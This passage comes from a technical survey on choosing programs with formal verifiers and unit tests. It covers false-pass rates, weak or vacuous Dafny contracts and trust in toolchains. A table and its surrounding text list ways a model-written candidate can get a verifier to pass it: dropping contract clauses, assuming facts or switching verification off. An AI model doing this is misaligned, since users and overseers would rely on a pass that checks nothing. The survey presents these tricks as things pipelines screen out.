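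The models were small or old by present standards, but the experiment separates two effects that are usually mixed up. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, the misleading sentence reduced the share of tasks with at least one right program among 64 samples from 90.5% to 84.0%. The share for which the system returned a right program fell more, from 85.8% to 72.0%. The misleading sentence therefore made right programs rarer and also made the system worse at choosing them, since the share of tasks on which it passed over an available right program rose from 4.7% to 12.0%.

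The model's tests explain much of this. The share of tests with list inputs that contradicted the misleading sentence fell by 18.9 percentage points. When He and colleagues kept the candidates the same and removed the sentence only from the test-writing prompt, the system passed over fewer correct programs with all three models they tried. Using outside evidence, such as a robustness check that did not rely on the misleading sentence, recovered more correct programs than adding samples or more tests of the same kind.

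This experiment did not use a formal verifier, but a model that misunderstands a request can also write a mistaken contract and a matching program, as GPT-4 did on some MBPP tasks. Drawing more samples from that model would mostly produce more programs with the same misunderstanding.

### What experiments with unit tests found

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) contains the best-known measurements of the precision ceiling. HumanEval and MBPP have only a few tests per problem, and each has an extended version with many more. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests to select programs and the extended ones to judge them. They collected at least 200 programs per model for each HumanEval problem and 50 for each MBPP problem. In one false pass, a program that should have returned the positive numbers in a list also rounded them to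 integers. The original tests missed the error because they contained only integers.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For some models, the share of passing programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's success rate with a single attempt, so resampling could not bring them level with GPT-4o, however many samples they drew. Much of the difference came from problems whose tests were poor. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems in this part of the analysis, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

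Stroebl and colleagues gave a right program a value of 1, no program a value of 0, and a wrong program a negative value. They ignored the cost of computing. When a wrong program had a value of −4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. These models are now of historical interest, but the reasoning about when to stop sampling still applies.

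For a single task with known p, t and f, there would be no such optimum. More sampling would always help if the passing programs were valuable enough on average; otherwise, it would be better not to sample at all. With f = 0.05 in the table above, sampling breaks even when a wrong program does three times as much harm as a right one does good. Limiting the number of attempts makes sense because the task's difficulty is unknown, and each failure is evidence that the task is hard.

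Stroebl and colleagues' model of Llama 3.1 8B shows how fast this happens. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. Every correct program passes, and so do a quarter of wrong ones. If the first attempt passes, the program is wrong 16% of the time. If the first attempt fails and the second passes, the program is wrong 42% of the time, because most easy tasks have already produced a passing program. If the first two fail and the third passes, it is wrong 58% of the time. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the pipeline should therefore stop after two attempts.

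*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same tendency from the observed pass rate. If every right answer passes, a fraction f of wrong answers pass, and one candidate in N passes overall, then the share of passes that are wrong is f(N − 1)/(1 − f). With f = 0.05, about 5% of passes are wrong on a task where half the candidates pass, and about 47% are wrong where a tenth pass. Human experts who rechecked accepted answers to maths problems also found more errors where the model had needed more samples.

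A late pass is therefore suspicious if tasks differ mainly in difficulty, but an *early* pass is suspicious if they differ mainly in the quality of their specifications. In the example where a fifth of the tasks have weak specifications, 40% of programs that pass on the first draw are wrong. When the first pass comes on the tenth draw, fewer than 1% are wrong, because a program would almost certainly have passed a weak specification sooner. Real tasks differ in both respects, so the number of attempts before a pass is a poor guide to whether the program is correct unless one knows which difference matters more.

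*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) tested 17 models on HumanEval and found that stronger models' wrong programs passed the original tests more often, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The paper describes this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, whereas this is the share of wrong programs that pass. A stronger model can score higher on this measure and lower on theirs. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and all right programs pass. Then about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's wrong programs pass more often, probably because they are near misses, but there are far fewer of them.

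The HumanEval and MBPP results reuse the programs that Stroebl and colleagues released, so they are not independent confirmation. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* adds new evidence by running 80,403 programs for contest problems, and it finds the same ordering. So f depends on both the model and the filter, and a pipeline's operators need to remeasure it when they change models.

### Proof checkers as oracles

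Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers from the ceiling. They class proof checkers as "oracle" verifiers, which never accept a wrong answer, and unit tests as imperfect ones. This is right for a theorem that already has a formal statement. The task is to prove that statement, so any valid proof is a right answer, and f = 0 apart from bugs in the checker and loopholes such as Lean's `sorry`. All the proof-checker studies in their survey are about mathematics. Brown and colleagues also used Lean for mathematics, on 130 problems that already had formal statements.

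When a specification may be wrong, the share of a model's wrong programs that the verifier accepts, f, depends on what "wrong" means. If it means failing to meet the specification, f = 0, because the proof establishes that the program meets it. If it means failing to meet the intent, f is the share of wrong programs that the specification allows and the verifier accepts. Mathematics has the same difficulty when a model translates an informal problem into Lean. Brown and colleagues suggested such translation as a way to make more tasks checkable, but it works only if the formal statement matches the original problem.

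Stroebl and colleagues were less concerned about right answers that fail, because one can usually generate more samples until one passes. They noted that a filter might reject *every* right answer to a task, but were unsure whether this happens in practice. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 contest problems, the tests rejected at least some solutions known to be correct. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a case in which three models produced identical currency figures that differed from the grader's reference answer. The reference contained a scale factor that the specification had never defined, so more sampling from the written specification could not reliably have produced that number. If t = 0 for a task and f is above zero, every program that passes is wrong.

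### Estimating the false-pass rate from a labelled pilot

Operators can calculate s, the rate at which candidates pass, from a pipeline's logs, but they can't calculate p, t or f because nobody has recorded which candidates are right. To estimate these, they can run a labelled pilot. They choose a set of tasks like those the pipeline will face, obtain specifications in the usual way, sample a few dozen programs per task and run the verifier on all of them, including those the pipeline would normally skip after an earlier one passed. Then they determine which programs are right, usually with a thorough set of tests, and estimate f by dividing the number of wrong programs that pass by the total number of wrong programs.

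The tests used to label programs as right or wrong must not be used to select them. Otherwise, every program the pipeline returns passes them, and the estimated number of wrong programs returned is zero whatever the true number is. Stroebl and colleagues note that their own results would have been invisible if the original HumanEval tests had been used both to select programs and to label them. The labelling tests should also come from the request rather than the specification, since tests derived from a weak contract would have the same gaps. Any wrong program that passes the labelling tests counts as right, which makes the estimate of f too low.

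Suppose a pilot has 50 tasks with 20 programs each, and the tests show that 800 of the 1,000 programs are wrong. If 40 of these pass the verifier, the average f is 0.05. The average is the same whether those 40 are spread across the pilot or come from just three tasks on which almost every wrong program passes, but in the second case the remedy is to repair three specifications. The average can also give a bad forecast. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the tasks are weakly specified, the average f of 0.1 would imply a ceiling of 60%, but the true ceiling across all tasks is 85%.

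For the same reason, the number of tasks matters more than the number of programs per task. A thousand programs for one task test only that task's specification, however thoroughly. If a pilot of 50 randomly chosen tasks finds no weak specifications, up to 6% of specifications could still be weak, at the 95% confidence level.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* uses a method called SPLIT to turn such a pilot into a plan. SPLIT estimates how p, t and f vary across the pilot tasks, pulling the noisier estimates for individual tasks towards the overall pattern. It then uses the success formula to predict the result of each combination of models, sample counts and checks within the budget, and picks the best. On tasks outside the pilot, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best combination in hindsight in every setting. Fixed rules such as "use the strongest model" each lost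 at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

On a set of software repair tasks with a language-model judge, the version that let the filter's accuracy vary by task fell 0.33 points short of the best choice, compared with 2.36 points for the version that assumed one accuracy for all tasks. For a single attempt, the best plan was to use no filter. A filter with a fixed threshold reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected good patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. That calculation treats returning nothing as being as bad as returning a wrong patch, and a user who asked for a verified program might disagree.

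None of the filters in these experiments was a formal verifier, so SPLIT's results do not directly show how well it would work for planning a Dafny or Lean pipeline. The formula would apply in the same way, provided the pilot's specifications are typical of those used later. But each new task brings a new specification, and although the pilot gives an estimate of how many are likely to be weak, someone has to examine the specifications to find out which ones.

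## What a verifier's pass and a verifier's failure each establish

A specification can help to choose a program only if the verifier has checked the program against it, and a pass does not guarantee that this happened. A pass shows that every proof obligation the verifier generated from the file holds, provided that everything the file assumes is true and the tools work correctly. If the postcondition is among those obligations, the program meets it for every input that satisfies the precondition.

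The verifier generates obligations only from what the file contains. Suppose a model writes the maximum procedure like this:

```
method Max(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
{
  m := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts a procedure that returns 0 for every list, because nothing in its file rules that out. Dafny has established only that the procedure terminates without a run-time error.

### Acceptance, binding and fidelity

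People mean many different things when they call a system formally verified (Keles, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, 2026). *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) distinguishes three of them. Acceptance means the verifier reports no errors. Binding means the contract it checked refers to the pipeline's intended specification. Fidelity means this specification captures what the user wanted.

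Binding can fail when a pipeline keeps the specification in a separate file. That file might define a predicate, a named condition such as `MaxCorrect(s, m)`, which the program's contract is supposed to invoke with the line `ensures MaxCorrect(s, m)`. If the model leaves out that line, the verifier accepts the program without checking it against the predicate.

To measure how often this happens, Vempaty and colleagues reran a pipeline that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025. In this pipeline, a model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and Dafny's compiler translates it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues kept the original prompt but used Claude Opus 4.7, and drew ten samples for each problem in three benchmarks.

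| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs sampled | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Of those accepted, had any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Of those accepted, referred to a predicate or function from the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The likely reason is the prompt, whose worked example has a procedure without a postcondition and a main program full of `expect` statements. Dafny assumes these statements are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs, although they look like tests inside the proof. Vempaty and colleagues object to using the acceptance rate to summarise the pipeline, but they do not consider the missing postconditions a defect of the pipeline.

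Of the accepted HumanEval programs without a postcondition, 94.2% passed the benchmark's original tests. On the larger HumanEval+ test set, 1,270 of the 1,640 programs passed and 370 failed. Dafny had rejected only 15 programs, so at least 355 of the 370 that failed these tests had passed the verifier. Therefore f, the probability that a wrong program passes the verifier, is at least 0.96. At most 78% of the accepted programs passed HumanEval+, compared with 77% of all the programs, so filtering with the verifier made almost no difference.

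Programs with a postcondition passed the original tests 80.2% of the time, less often than programs without one. Only 86 HumanEval programs had a postcondition, and the model may write them mostly for harder problems, so the difference does not show that writing postconditions does harm.

Vempaty and colleagues propose a quick check for binding. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the `ensures` clauses of a procedure, Ids(Eᵢ) the names that appear in clause Eᵢ, and Preds(S) the predicates and functions that the specification S defines. The procedure passes the check if

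n ≥ 1 and, for at least one i, Ids(Eᵢ) ∩ Preds(S) ≠ ∅

At least one clause must mention something the specification defines. The check reads only the program's syntax, so it needs no solver and takes less than 10 milliseconds per component.

The paper warns that a meaningful postcondition also fails the check if it is written inline. For example, the maximum contract with `ensures m in s` and the line about every element determines the right answer completely, but it names no predicate from a separate file. A contract does pass, however, if it names a predicate that is always true, or if `MaxCorrect` requires only that the result is at least zero. A program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] would meet that second contract. The 1.9% therefore measures how many programs followed a particular convention. The 5.3% is better evidence about missing contracts because it counts postconditions of any form.

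The convention comes from VCG, the authors' pipeline, which rejects any component that fails the check and so scores 100% by construction. In an internal audit before they added the check, roughly 27% of the components Dafny accepted failed it, although they note that validating this estimate would require the original records. Binding does not guarantee fidelity either, since more than a tenth of VCG's fully verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests.

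### Assumptions that a pipeline must reject

A contract with the right postcondition doesn't help if the file also lets the verifier assume that postcondition without proof. *AxDafny*'s acceptance checks suggest a general list of what a pipeline should reject.

| A candidate that… | Consequence if the pipeline keeps it |
|---|---|
| removes or rewrites a clause of the supplied contract | The verifier checks an easier contract |
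| states a fact for the verifier to assume | Later proofs may depend on a falsehood |
| turns off verification for part of the file | That part generates no obligations |
| declares a procedure whose code is outside the file | The verifier trusts a contract it has not checked |
| redefines a term that the contract uses | The contract looks the same but demands less |

*AxDafny* starts with the checks that take little compute. It confirms that every clause of the original contract is still present and searches the text for constructs that bypass a proof. Then it runs Dafny. Finally, another language model checks for tricks that a text search would miss, such as a predicate that the first model has rewritten to be trivially true. This reviewer may miss a trick or reject a good program, but it cannot get a program accepted after Dafny has rejected it.

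The clause comparison can itself miss a changed specification, because it requires the original clauses to remain but allows new ones for the contracts of helper procedures. A candidate for the maximum task could keep `requires |s| > 0`, add `requires |s| == 1`, and return `s[0]`. The program would pass the comparison and be correct for one-element lists, the only lists it now has to handle. The scoring rules for *AxDafny*'s benchmark prevent this by forbidding any change to the supplied specification. A pipeline that inserts the model's code into a locked file, as Bursuc and colleagues' does, also avoids the problem.

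Some assumptions are legitimate. For example, verifying a program that reads a file requires assumptions about how the operating system behaves. A pipeline that allows such assumptions should list them alongside the pass, because the result holds only where they are true.

### From the verified file to the running program

The proofs may cover only part of the program that users run. Emergence AI's *VCG*, a company post on the Python version of the pipeline, describes the output as a runnable package with a Dafny certificate for each verified component. The code connecting these components may have no certificate. For Rust, Vempaty and colleagues made every component a verification target so that the package would contain no unverified connecting code.

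kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* shows what can go wrong outside the proofs. Its author took an implementation of zlib, a compression library, that had been proved correct in Lean, and fuzzed it, which means running it on large numbers of generated inputs. One fault was in the archive parser, which nobody had verified and which an attacker could make run out of memory. Another was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

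Neither fault contradicts the proof. The overflow is more awkward because it is in the toolchain, which anyone relying on a pass has to trust, so it could affect other Lean programs. Lean's small kernel does not protect against this, because it only checks proofs and plays no part when the compiled program runs.

#### Translation

The program that runs is often a translation of the one that was verified. In the rerun of the Dafny-to-Python pipeline, 209 of the 9,731 accepted LiveCodeBench programs failed to compile to Python. Such failures are visible, but a compiler that silently changed a program's behaviour would leave the user with a valid proof about a different program. For a subset of Dafny that includes recursive calls, loops and arrays, researchers have proved that a compiler and the step that generates proof obligations are both correct. Users of a pipeline built on those tools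 would have to take less of it on trust.

FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its collaborators, has a gap of this kind that its developers acknowledge. It produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model generated a given reply. Two programs can check this evidence. The Lean proof covers a slow one written in Lean, while a fast one written in C++ is meant for everyday use. The two agreed on every test, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Someone has to compare the Lean statements by hand.

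Existing code can also be translated into a formal model. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had an LLM formalise one of the company's software kits in Lean, which led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. They call this an excellent way to find bugs but argue that it does not yet answer whether the code is correct, because the proof covers only the LLM's formal version of the code. If that version leaves out a race condition, a proof about it cannot exclude one in the code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a firm that sells verification, but their argument does not depend on that.

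#### Integers

Integers can also behave differently after translation. *AxDafny* gives the example of a verified Dafny procedure that sums the whole numbers from 0 to n. Its contract requires n to be zero or more and the result to equal n(n + 1)/2. Python's integers, like Dafny's, have no upper limit, so a Python translation gives the same answers. A translation that uses 32-bit signed integers can overflow, because their largest value is 2,147,483,647. The sum is 2,147,450,880 for n = 65,535, which fits, but 2,147,516,416 for n = 65,536, which is too large. If overflow wraps around, the program returns −2,147,450,880 instead.

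The Dafny proof remains valid because it did not cover 32-bit arithmetic. The remedy is to include the 32-bit limit in the program that the verifier checks. In Verus, a version with 32-bit variables would fail verification until someone added a precondition that n is at most 65,535.

#### Proofs about compiled code

One way to avoid trusting the compiler is to verify its output. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how a Google DeepMind team verified an Arm binary of libsignal, the library behind the Signal messaging app, instead of its source code. The team's agents produced 5.3 million lines of Lean to show that the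 instructions in the binary behave as required.

This means trusting a description of the machine instead of a compiler. For libsignal, agents first had to define in Lean what each processor instruction does, how memory and system calls work, and how Linux runs a process. If one of those definitions differs from the real machine, the proof does not establish how the code behaves on that machine. The Anthropic project's proofs have similar limits. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, they cover 239 entry points and apply only to single-threaded, statically linked programs for RISC-V processors in a modelled Linux environment. They establish that the code does not crash under stated conditions, but not that it returns the right output.

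#### Reports of bugs in verified code

A report of bugs in verified software is hard to interpret if it leaves out what the proofs covered, because a bug could come from a weak specification, unverified code or the toolchain, and each would need a different repair. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) is part of a dispute over cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a firm that sells verified code. Symbolic Software reported five vulnerabilities and says that Cryspen responded by blocking its GitHub account and closing its proposed fixes.

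An Inc. Russia article about Antithesis, a company that tests software in simulations with deliberate faults, gives even less detail. It reports that Antithesis's chief executive, Will Wilson, said a mathematical proof does not protect against hardware failures or user errors. According to the article, the company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found further flaws in the code. The article cites no source for this and does not identify the code, the flaws or the properties that the proofs covered.

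The claim is plausible, since testing can reach parts of a system that no proof covers. But the account is second-hand and unconfirmed, and Antithesis has an interest in it, since its press release (Antithesis, 2026) promotes the company's own testing as the missing check on AI-written code. Without knowing what the proofs covered, we cannot tell whether the tests exposed a faulty specification or examined something the proofs did not cover.

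### Three explanations for a failed proof

A failed proof is more ambiguous than a pass. The program may violate the contract, or the contract may be wrong. For example, no program can satisfy a contract that requires the maximum to be in the list and also greater than every element. The program and the contract may also both be correct, but the prover (the solver, or the model that writes the proof) has not found a proof.

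Error messages do not always distinguish these cases. Suppose the maximum program is correct but lacks its third invariant, which states that no element examined so far exceeds m. A solver could then return the counterexample s = [7, 3], k = 2 and m = 3. It satisfies the two remaining invariants because k is within bounds and m is in the list. The loop has ended, and the postcondition is false because 7 exceeds 3. But the program never reaches this state, since it sets m to 7 at the start and keeps it there.

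When run on [7, 3], the program returns 7, so this counterexample shows only that the proof is incomplete. The program might still fail on some other list. If it had returned 3, it would have violated the contract, and someone would have had to check what was intended to decide whether the program or the contract was wrong.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into the same ambiguity when they tried to judge specifications in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* They first tried to prove that a known correct program met each specification, but the proofs were so complex that they were hard to automate even when the specification was right. They therefore switched to an easier task that involves no program. Given an input and the correct output from a test, the model has to prove in Rocq that the specification accepts the pair.

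The provers were tested on specifications for all 164 HumanEval problems, written and reviewed by people with years of theorem-proving experience. Each problem had about 756 test cases on average, and the model had up to three attempts at each proof, with error messages provided between attempts. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of six models, proved the first test case for 75.61% of the specifications but proved all the cases for only 30.49%, or 50 of the 164. Claude 4.5 Opus came second with 19.51%.

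If the researchers had treated a failed proof as evidence of a bad specification, they would have thrown out more than two-thirds of the experts' specifications. Some of those may contain errors, and the researchers do not claim otherwise. The criterion is also strict, since one missing proof among hundreds counts as a failure. But the wording of a specification also affected whether the proofs succeeded. When Yang and colleagues wrote a second version of the set without recursive function definitions, Gemini's success rate dropped notably, although both versions were meant to describe the same behaviour.

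These models date from late 2025, and provers have improved. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* tested Claude Code on CLEVER, a benchmark of verifiable programming problems in Lean. For 87.5% of the problems, the system proved that a program met a correct reference specification. Yang and colleagues cite a success rate of 0.621% for CLEVER's original end-to-end task, which also required the model to write a specification and prove it equivalent to a reference. The tasks differ, so the two rates do not directly measure progress, but they show that a failure rate means little without details of the prover and the task.

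A better prover also makes each failure more informative. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a rejected program is right is

p(1 − t) / [p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the share of candidates that are right and t the probability that a right one passes. Suppose half the candidates are right and 5% of wrong ones pass. If the prover succeeds on 30% of right programs, 42% of the rejected programs are right. If it succeeds on 90%, only 10% of them are. The first pipeline's rejects are worth another attempt at a proof, while the second pipeline would usually do better to write a new program.

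### How false rejections favour programs that are easy to prove

Some correct programs are more likely to pass than others. Suppose that, of 100 correct programs for a task, 80 use a fast but intricate algorithm and 20 use a slow, obvious one. The model proves 10% of the fast programs and 60% of the slow ones, so eight fast programs and twelve slow ones pass. The slow algorithm therefore accounts for 20% of the correct programs but 60% of the passing ones. If the pipeline returns the first program that passes, drawing more samples does not change that proportion. A pipeline that compares the speed of several passing programs can correct for this if at least one fast program has passed.

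During repair, a model that repeatedly fails to prove a fast program correct may also replace it with a slow one that it can prove, and the contract does not penalize slowness.

*AxDafny*'s results fit this pattern. Of its 75 verified programs for easy contest problems, 32 passed the contest's tests after translation into Python, 39 ran out of time and 4 ran out of memory. Its developers suggest that agents can produce programs that are easier to verify but inefficient. They also blame the translation, because Dafny's sets and maps can be slower in Python than native ones. It isn't clear how much of the slowness comes from selecting programs that pass verification, without a comparison to correct programs that failed it.

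If the contract is weak, wrong programs can be easier to verify than right ones. A program that returns a constant requires almost no proof. A correct program for the same task may require proof that every index is in range and every loop terminates, even if the contract places no condition on the result. Wrong programs can then pass at a higher rate (f) than right ones (t). Suppose the model is right half the time, and 60% of its right programs and 90% of its wrong ones pass. Only 40% of the passing programs are right, so the user would do better to take the model's first program without running the verifier.

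## How a specification can accept a wrong program

A wrong program can pass verification if the contract allows its wrong behavior, without any trick or fault in the tools. The proof is then valid, and the pipeline will keep accepting such programs until someone changes the contract.

The contract for the maximum has three conditions: the list is not empty, the result is in the list, and no element exceeds the result. Each row of this table except the last shows the contract with a different flaw.

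| Fault | Contract | Wrong program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing clause | Keeps `m in s` but drops the condition on the other elements | Returns the first element |
| Near-empty postcondition | Requires only `m >= 0` | Always returns 0 |
| Precondition that excludes real inputs | Adds the precondition that no element is negative | Starts from `m := 0`, so it returns 0 for [−3, −1] |
| Precondition that no input meets | Adds the precondition `s[i] != s[j]` for all positions i and j | Always returns 42 |
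| Wrong task | Requires that no element is *below* the result | Returns the minimum |
| Unstated concern | Original contract | Prints the whole list, then returns the maximum |

### Missing clauses and near-empty postconditions

A missing clause is easy to overlook because the remaining clauses are all correct. A reader who checks whether `ensures m in s` is true of the maximum will find that it is. To notice the omission, the reader has to think of a wrong answer that also satisfies the clause, such as 3 for [3, 7, 5].

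Wang and colleagues give an example from a task that asks for a shortest list in a collection. The model's contract required the result to be as short as the shortest list, but did not require it to come from the collection. If the collection contains [1, 2] and [3], the contract allows [9].

The contract with only `m >= 0` is both too strong and too weak. It forbids −1, the right answer for [−3, −1], so no right program can pass, but it accepts a program that always returns 0. Every program the pipeline returns will therefore be wrong, however many it samples.

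*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) found a near-empty contract of this kind in a published benchmark, which had labelled it strong. The task is to calculate how many rungs must be added to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. The contract requires only that the answer is at least zero. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the benchmark's program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also verifies.

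Whether a weak contract is a fault depends on its purpose. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) illustrates VeriFast, a verifier for programs that manipulate memory, with a C function that appends a value to a linked list. The function's contract states that it takes a list without cycles and returns one. VeriFast also checks that the function accesses only memory it is entitled to use. This is useful to a programmer who has already written the function and wants to rule out memory errors. But a function that returned the list unchanged would meet the same contract, so a pipeline could not rely on the contract to select a program that appends anything.

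The problem also arises outside Dafny and VeriFast. *Spec-Harness* (2026), which deals with contracts for Java methods, points out that a successful proof does not show how much of a method's behaviour the contract describes.

### Preconditions that cover too few inputs

Adding a condition to a postcondition makes a specification stronger, but adding one to a precondition makes it weaker, because the program has to handle fewer inputs. If the contract for the maximum covers only lists without negative numbers, a program can do anything with [−3, −1] and still satisfy the contract. The postcondition is still correct, so a reader who checks only the `ensures` lines will find nothing wrong.

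The harm depends on what code calls the program. In a fully verified system, the verifier would reject a call that might pass a list with negative numbers, so someone would notice the restriction. If the pipeline translates the program into Python and ordinary code calls it, nothing enforces the precondition unless the translation adds a check. Without that check, the caller gets 0 and no indication that it may be wrong.

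An off-by-one error in a bound can also make a specification accept a wrong program. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, gives the example of a function that removes the element at position k from an array. The correct precondition is that k is less than the array's size. If the precondition instead requires k to be less than the size minus one, it excludes the last element, so a program that fails only on that element could pass. A bound of the size plus one would allow k to equal the size, and the program would then have to remove an element that does not exist.

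A precondition that no input meets is an extreme case. Suppose the contract's author wants to exclude lists with repeated numbers and writes:

```
requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < |s| && 0 <= j < |s| ==> s[i] != s[j]
```

The line mistakenly omits the condition that i and j must differ. When both are 0, it requires s[0] to differ from itself, which is impossible for any non-empty list. The other precondition excludes the empty list, so the two can't both be satisfied, although each could be on its own. Because the verifier assumes both, they have the same effect as `assume(false)`. A program that always returns 42 can therefore pass, although the solver may need a hint to find the contradiction.

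### A precise contract for the wrong task

Reversing the inequality in the contract for the maximum turns it into a contract for the minimum. The reversed contract is complete, since it fixes exactly one output for every non-empty list, but that output is wrong for nearly all of them. A program that returns the maximum cannot pass.

People would probably notice a reversed inequality in a contract, but a misreading of the request is harder to spot because the resulting contract looks sensible. Suppose a user asks for the largest change in a list of daily changes to a bank balance, meaning the largest in either direction. For [−9, 4] the user wants −9, but the original contract for the maximum requires 4. That contract defines the maximum correctly, so a reader would have to know what the user meant to see that it is the wrong contract.

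Silva and colleagues also found this kind of fault when they re-examined contracts from Misu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4 and PaLM-2. The original raters had called one contract weak, but Silva and colleagues proved that it allows only one output for each input. Comparing it with the task, they found that this output was not the one the task described, so the contract was faulty, as the raters had thought, but not too loose.

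### Concerns that the contract leaves out

A contract for finding the maximum usually does not mention running time, so a program that compares every element with every other one can pass, as the slow contest programs in *AxDafny* did.

Specifications often omit side effects and security too. Dafny lets a procedure change existing objects only if its contract permits it, but by default it lets a procedure print. A contract that describes only the result therefore does not forbid a program from printing the list, and if the list contains salaries, they may all end up in a log file.

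A verifier's built-in checks cover some concerns that a contract leaves out. Dafny checks for termination and valid indices whether or not the contract mentions them, and VeriFast checks memory access. Other concerns are hard to add even when the author remembers them. Wang and colleagues reviewed the contracts that came with their benchmark tasks and found three with a property that a Verus contract cannot express.

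### Contracts that are too strong

Suppose the user wants the *position* of the largest number and does not mind which position the program returns if several tie for largest. The contract also requires every earlier element to be smaller. For [7, 7], only the first position satisfies the contract, so the verifier rejects any program that returns the last one. This is a false rejection, because such a program does what the user wants.

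A contract that is slightly too strong often does little harm. Suppose 80% of a model's programs are right, half of those return the first of several equal positions and half the last, and the model can prove 60% of the programs that meet the contract. Adding a clause that specifies which position to return cuts the share of samples that are right and pass from 48% to 24%. If the pipeline draws ten samples, the chance that at least one right program passes falls from 99.9% to 94%. The main harm is wasted samples, rather than the wrong program that a slightly too weak contract can give the user.

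The consequences are much worse if no correct program satisfies the contract. Removing the precondition `|s| > 0` from the contract for the maximum has this effect. The program must then also handle the empty list, and the postcondition requires the result to be an element of the list. An empty list has no elements, so every program fails. The pipeline returns nothing, and after enough failures someone may think to check the contract. But if the pipeline has the model keep repairing its programs, the model will waste all its repair rounds on programs that were correct from the start.

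### Strong, weak, vacuous and infeasible contracts

Silva and colleagues define four terms by counting the outputs that a contract allows. Let P be the precondition and Q the postcondition of a specification S. X_P is the set of inputs x that satisfy P, and A_S(x) is the set of outputs y for which Q(x, y) holds. Then S is

- strong if X_P is not empty and A_S(x) has exactly one member for every x in X_P;
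- weak if A_S(x) has more than one member for some x in X_P;
- vacuous if X_P is empty;
- infeasible if A_S(x) is empty for some x in X_P.

The next table applies these definitions to versions of the contract for the maximum.

| Contract | Outputs allowed for [3, 7, 5] | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | Strong |
| Only `m in s` required of the result | 3, 5 or 7 | Weak |
| Only `m >= 0` required of the result | 0, 1, 2 and so on | Weak |
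| No element below the result | 3 | Strong |
| Original, for lists without negative numbers | 7 | Strong |
| Original, with the faulty condition on repeated numbers | None, since no list meets the precondition | Vacuous |
| Original, without `\|s\| > 0` | 7, but nothing for the empty list | Infeasible |

Three of these contracts are strong, meaning that they allow only one output for each input they cover, but only the original is right. The contract for the minimum requires the wrong output for [3, 7, 5], and the one for lists without negative numbers does not cover [−3, −1]. A strong contract can therefore require an output the user did not want, or fail to cover inputs the user cares about. Silva and colleagues call their labels intrinsic because the labels depend only on the contract, whereas those in the benchmarks they studied are meant to compare the contract with a task description.

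A weak contract can be the right one for a task. Suppose a user asks for a shortest route between two towns, and two routes are both 5 km long. A contract that requires a valid route no longer than any other allows both, and the user would accept either. To make the contract strong, its author would have to add an arbitrary rule for choosing between equal routes, and the pipeline would then reject correct programs that follow a different rule. The definitions of weak and strong contracts assume that a program always gives the same output for the same input, so they do not apply to a program that shuffles a list at random.

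Silva and colleagues use "vacuous" only for preconditions. They call a contract weak if its postcondition is true of every output. Other researchers call such a contract vacuous too.

### Opposite meanings of "complete"

Researchers also disagree about what "complete" means. Ye and colleagues call a specification sound if it accepts only correct programs, and complete if it accepts every correct program. Wang and colleagues use the words the same way when they compare a contract with a reference. By this definition, the contract with only `m in s` is complete because the correct program satisfies it, but it is not sound because a program that returns the first element also satisfies it.

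Vempaty and colleagues, by contrast, would call the same contract incomplete, because their definition covers any specification that allows outputs a test would reject. According to Silva and colleagues, Endres and colleagues measure completeness as the share of faulty programs that a specification rejects, which is close to what Ye and colleagues mean by soundness. So a report that 90% of a model's specifications are complete could mean that few of them reject correct programs or that few accept wrong ones.

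The word "complete" can be ambiguous in a title. The title of VeriAct (2026), which *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) cites, refers to "correct and complete formal specifications", and a reader would have to look up its definition of "complete". The terms "too weak" and "too strong" avoid this problem because they show the direction of the fault.

### What happened when models wrote 13,716 contracts

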